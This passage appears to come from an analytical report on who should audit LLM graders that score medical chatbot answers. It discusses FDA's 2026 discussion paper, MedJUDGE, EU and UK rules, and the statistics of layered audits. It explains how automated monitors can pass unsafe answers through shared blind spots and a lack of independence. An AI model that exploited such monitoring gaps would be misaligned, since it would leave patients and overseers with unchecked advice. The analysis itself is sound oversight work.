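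Step 4 creates a further problem if a team repeatedly adjusts a grader's training and retests it on the same answers. Suppose ten versions of a grader would each agree with physicians on 85% of answers in the long run. If their errors were unrelated, the best of the ten would typically agree with physicians on about 91% of a test set of 80 answers, purely by chance. An auditor should therefore use answers that the team has not used to train or test any version.

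Li, Akhtar and colleagues propose MedJUDGE, a framework that focuses more on the consequences of errors. It has three pillars (validity, safety and accountability) and three tiers of clinical risk. A hospital could use the tiers to require little evidence for a grader that ranks draft chatbots in a laboratory and much more for one that approves advice about chest pain. Accountability would mean naming in advance who is responsible if a grader wrongly passes an answer.

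Li, Akhtar and colleagues intend MedJUDGE as guidance for graders in use, but it is a conceptual framework. None of the studies they reviewed measured stability over time, so those studies provide no basis for a monitoring schedule.

### FDA's discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published a discussion paper titled *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to the agency's web page, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. It sets no expectations about evidence and leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

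FDA would judge the risk of each device function by how independently it acts, from supplying information to taking action by itself, and by how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares companies for FDA review, gives some of the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high-risk, although both functions only supply information. A function for patients may also count as riskier than one for clinicians, because patients can't check the output.

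The activity axis distinguishes action under a clinician's supervision from fully autonomous action. If a hospital let a grader approve a chatbot's prescriptions in place of a clinician, it would struggle to claim that a clinician still supervised the prescribing, no matter how accurate the grader was.

For evaluation before sale, FDA is considering a "competency-based approach" modelled on how medicine assesses clinicians. The agency reasons that a chatbot can't be tested on every question, just as doctors aren't tested on every possible case. The manufacturer would start with benchmarks for skills such as recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses and serving different groups of patients equally well. It would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. The options range from re-running old cases, through "shadow" use in which the people giving care don't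 see the device's output, to a prospective study with patients. FDA would not necessarily require a prospective study for every device.

The paper briefly addresses automated graders. FDA wants the experts who score a device's answers to be independent of both the manufacturer and the developer of the underlying model. According to the passage Innolitics quotes, that expectation "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM". An OpenAI model grading a device built on another OpenAI model would presumably not meet that expectation, nor would a version of PrecepTron that a manufacturer had trained to grade its own chatbot.

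Innolitics concludes that the FDA would accept a grader that is independent, qualified and validated against answers that people have scored. It infers a lot from one sentence in a paper that sets no policy, and it is paid to design such graders. Independence also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because graders from unrelated companies can miss the same errors.

FDA's options for monitoring a device already on sale include repeating the original benchmarks, having independent clinicians review a sample of real answers, and tracking drift. The agency asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of this work. It also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards.

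That exchange could work well if clinicians do enough of the monitoring. It would be much riskier if the same grader scored the device before approval and monitored it afterwards, because an error the grader couldn't detect would pass both checks.

FDA has not yet answered several of the questions that matter most for graders. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's alert, notes that the agency doesn't explain which software functions count as devices or specify how much testing each level of risk would require. A grader inside a chatbot that diagnoses patients might fall under FDA's authority as part of the device, while one that a hospital builds to compare chatbots might not.

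### More than 500 comments

The FDA's consultation closed on October 19 and drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, healthcare providers and device companies all took part.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants FDA to refine them. The Chamber, whose members include device manufacturers, AI developers and health systems, warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay useful products and discourage investment. It also asks FDA to exclude software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device. If a hospital's grader fell outside that definition, FDA would have no authority over it.

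Innolitics, which announced that it would file its own comment, wants to collect as much of the evidence as possible after the sale instead of before it. It argues that a study before launch tests one version on one group of patients, while continuous monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The argument is good for problems that clinicians can find quickly and reverse, but weaker for rare, fatal errors, because patients would be harmed while the evidence accumulated.

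An earlier FDA consultation had exposed a disagreement about who should monitor AI devices. On September 30, 2025, FDA asked how to measure the devices' performance in real use, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. MedTech Dive reports that patients wanted stronger reporting after devices go on sale, and that medical groups thought manufacturers should be responsible for it. Device companies opposed universal monitoring requirements and asked FDA to rely on its existing rules.

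FDA still has no formal policy on generative AI devices. Rick Abramson, who directs its Digital Health Center of Excellence, told the news site STAT that the goal is "formal policy guidance", according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. On November 3, Reuter still described that policy as planned. Covington expects that it could take months or years. Some of it may need action by Congress. According to Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past*, the approach would almost certainly require changes to the law.

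### European and British rules

European law gives outside assessors a larger role. Under the EU's AI Act, independent third parties assess whether high-risk systems meet its requirements, according to Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*. These requirements were due to take effect in 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

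The Act's high-risk category covers AI used as a safety component of certain regulated products, including many medical devices. A grader that blocks unsafe answers inside such a device could qualify, but one that researchers use to rank chatbots almost certainly would not. In Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 cover software with a medical purpose such as diagnosis, so a grader inside a diagnostic chatbot would probably be assessed as part of the whole device.

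### Developer, hospital, outside body or regulator?

The table compares the candidates on what an auditor needs.

| | Independence | Access to data | Clinical competence | Cost | Power to stop use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Low | Full version records, but patient data only if hospitals share it | Varies | Low, if it already runs tests | Can withdraw the grader everywhere |
| Hospital | Moderate | Patient records and outcomes, but little about a commercial model | High | High for a small hospital | Can stop local use the same day |
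| Laboratory or professional body | High, unless developers fund it | Only what others supply | High, if it recruits clinicians | Hospitals can share it | None, unless a law or contract grants it |
| Regulator | High | Can require records for products it regulates | Needs outside clinicians | Falls on the public or on fees | Can stop sales nationally |

Developers can notice rare failures that no single hospital would recognise. An error that occurs once a year in each of 200 hospitals looks like chance to each hospital, but the developer could receive 200 reports of it. The medical groups that MedTech Dive describes want manufacturers to be responsible for reporting, and Innolitics argues that any serious manufacturer will monitor its product anyway. In its paper, FDA also expects the manufacturer to evaluate the finished device, according to Covington. But a developer loses sales when its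 grader fails an audit, so it shouldn't choose the answers, recruit the clinicians who score them, or decide alone whether the result is good enough.

Hospitals are plausible auditors because they have local knowledge and because, as Buckley and colleagues stress, a grader needs to be validated on each new task. A hospital can also find out what happened to a patient after the chatbot's answer. But it is only moderately independent, because it probably bought the grader to save clinicians' time and would not welcome an audit that sends thousands of answers back to them.

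An independent laboratory or professional body could audit a grader for many hospitals and split the cost among them. The audit of 2,200 answers, priced earlier at $110,000 using the American rate, would cost 50 hospitals $2,200 each. RAPS's *Experts propose new framework for overseeing GenAI* describes a more powerful version, a national review board with public and private backing that could certify clinical AI tools and revoke certification. The obstacles listed in the article include funding the board and building organisations with enough medical and technical skill. A shared audit can also show that a grader works on average across 50 hospitals even though it fails in one of them, so each hospital would still need a smaller sample of its own.

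Patients who want stronger reporting have good reason to look to a regulator, since voluntary audits are easy to postpone. FDA has made monitoring a condition of sale before. RAPS's *Generative AI* reports that the agency required manufacturers of one type of AI device to create and carry out a plan for managing its performance after launch. FDA has also suggested that AI developers could give it confidential files about their models. According to Innolitics, these could include commitments to announce updates, which would help an auditor reconstruct a grader's version history. Submitting the files would be voluntary, though, and FDA acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose.

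A regulator is unlikely to score thousands of chatbot answers itself. It can do more by deciding what an audit must contain, seeing the results, and stopping the product if the developer refuses to. The hospital is best placed to draw the sample, because it holds the answers and can see which patients received them. Outside clinicians should do the scoring, since they neither sold the grader nor depend on it to reduce their workload. The developer should supply the version history and pay part of the cost through a fund it doesn't control.

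This division could still fail if the supplier contract is weak. A hospital that learns of a model update six weeks late will have certified six weeks of answers with an untested grader. Covington notes that the FDA is asking about contracts and technical controls that would let device manufacturers detect such updates. Hospitals could ask for the same protection now, including advance notice and the right to keep the old version until the new one has been audited.

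### Who audits the auditor?

Auditors make mistakes too, so a sceptic could demand an endless chain of auditors, each checking the one before. In 2024, Innolitics proposed a scheme to FDA that it describes as "a judge for the judge". Engineers and radiologists would check the grader's verdicts, with a target of more than 95% acceptance, and a second leading model would check the first.

The human check is the valuable part of this scheme. But a single target for all verdicts would be weak, because a grader that passes every answer could meet it when unsafe answers are rare.

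How much a second grader helps depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. If the first passes 200 unsafe answers a month, and the second checks them, also misses 20% of unsafe answers, and makes errors unrelated to the first's, 40 will remain. If the two make mostly the same mistakes, and the second misses 80% of what the first missed, 160 will remain. The hospital can't find out which case applies by using a third model with the same weaknesses.

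The regress is a problem because no number of audit layers removes a mistake that all the checkers share. Extra layers would add little work. If clinicians audited 5% of 20,000 answers, other clinicians re-read 5% of that sample, and so on, the layers would take 1,000 readings, then 50, then two or three, so even an endless series would need fewer than 1,100.

One proposal is to end the chain of audits with independent clinicians, who would score a random sample of answers without knowing the grader's verdict. FDA's monitoring options include a review of this general kind. The audits would stop there because certifying an answer means claiming that clinicians would accept it if they read it. Clinicians who read it without the grader's influence test that claim directly, whereas another model can only predict what they would say.

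This ends the regress, but the clinicians can still be wrong. They disagree with each other, miss things when they are tired, and may all have learned the same outdated rule. Blinding hides the grader's verdict from them, but they may still recognise a chatbot's style and judge its answers more harshly or more kindly than a colleague's.

Patient outcomes are the other proposed stopping point, because a patient's recovery doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. But bad advice often does no harm. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells 100 people with chest pain to wait until morning, and five of them are having a heart attack. If the other 95 wake up well, outcomes would expose at most five of the 100 unsafe answers. Patients can also do badly after excellent advice, because some ignore it and others die despite following it.

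A decline also takes a long time to show up in patient outcomes. To have an 80% chance of noticing that serious harm had doubled from one to two patients per 1,000, a hospital would have to compare about 18,500 patients from before the change with the same number from after it. By the time it had enough patients, the chatbot, the grader and the patient population might all have changed. Many people who use a consumer chatbot also never appear in a hospital's records.

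A research team from Germany and Britain has proposed building mandatory feedback tools into the screens of medical AI products, according to Medical Device Network. The tools would reveal some problems sooner, but only those that users recognise.

Patient outcomes are therefore a poor measure of how often a grader passes unsafe answers, but they can reveal a mistake that every reviewer missed. If patients who follow a chatbot's antibiotic advice keep coming back with the same infection, the hospital has reason to question the recommended dose, even though the grader, the original panel and the outside clinicians all accepted it.
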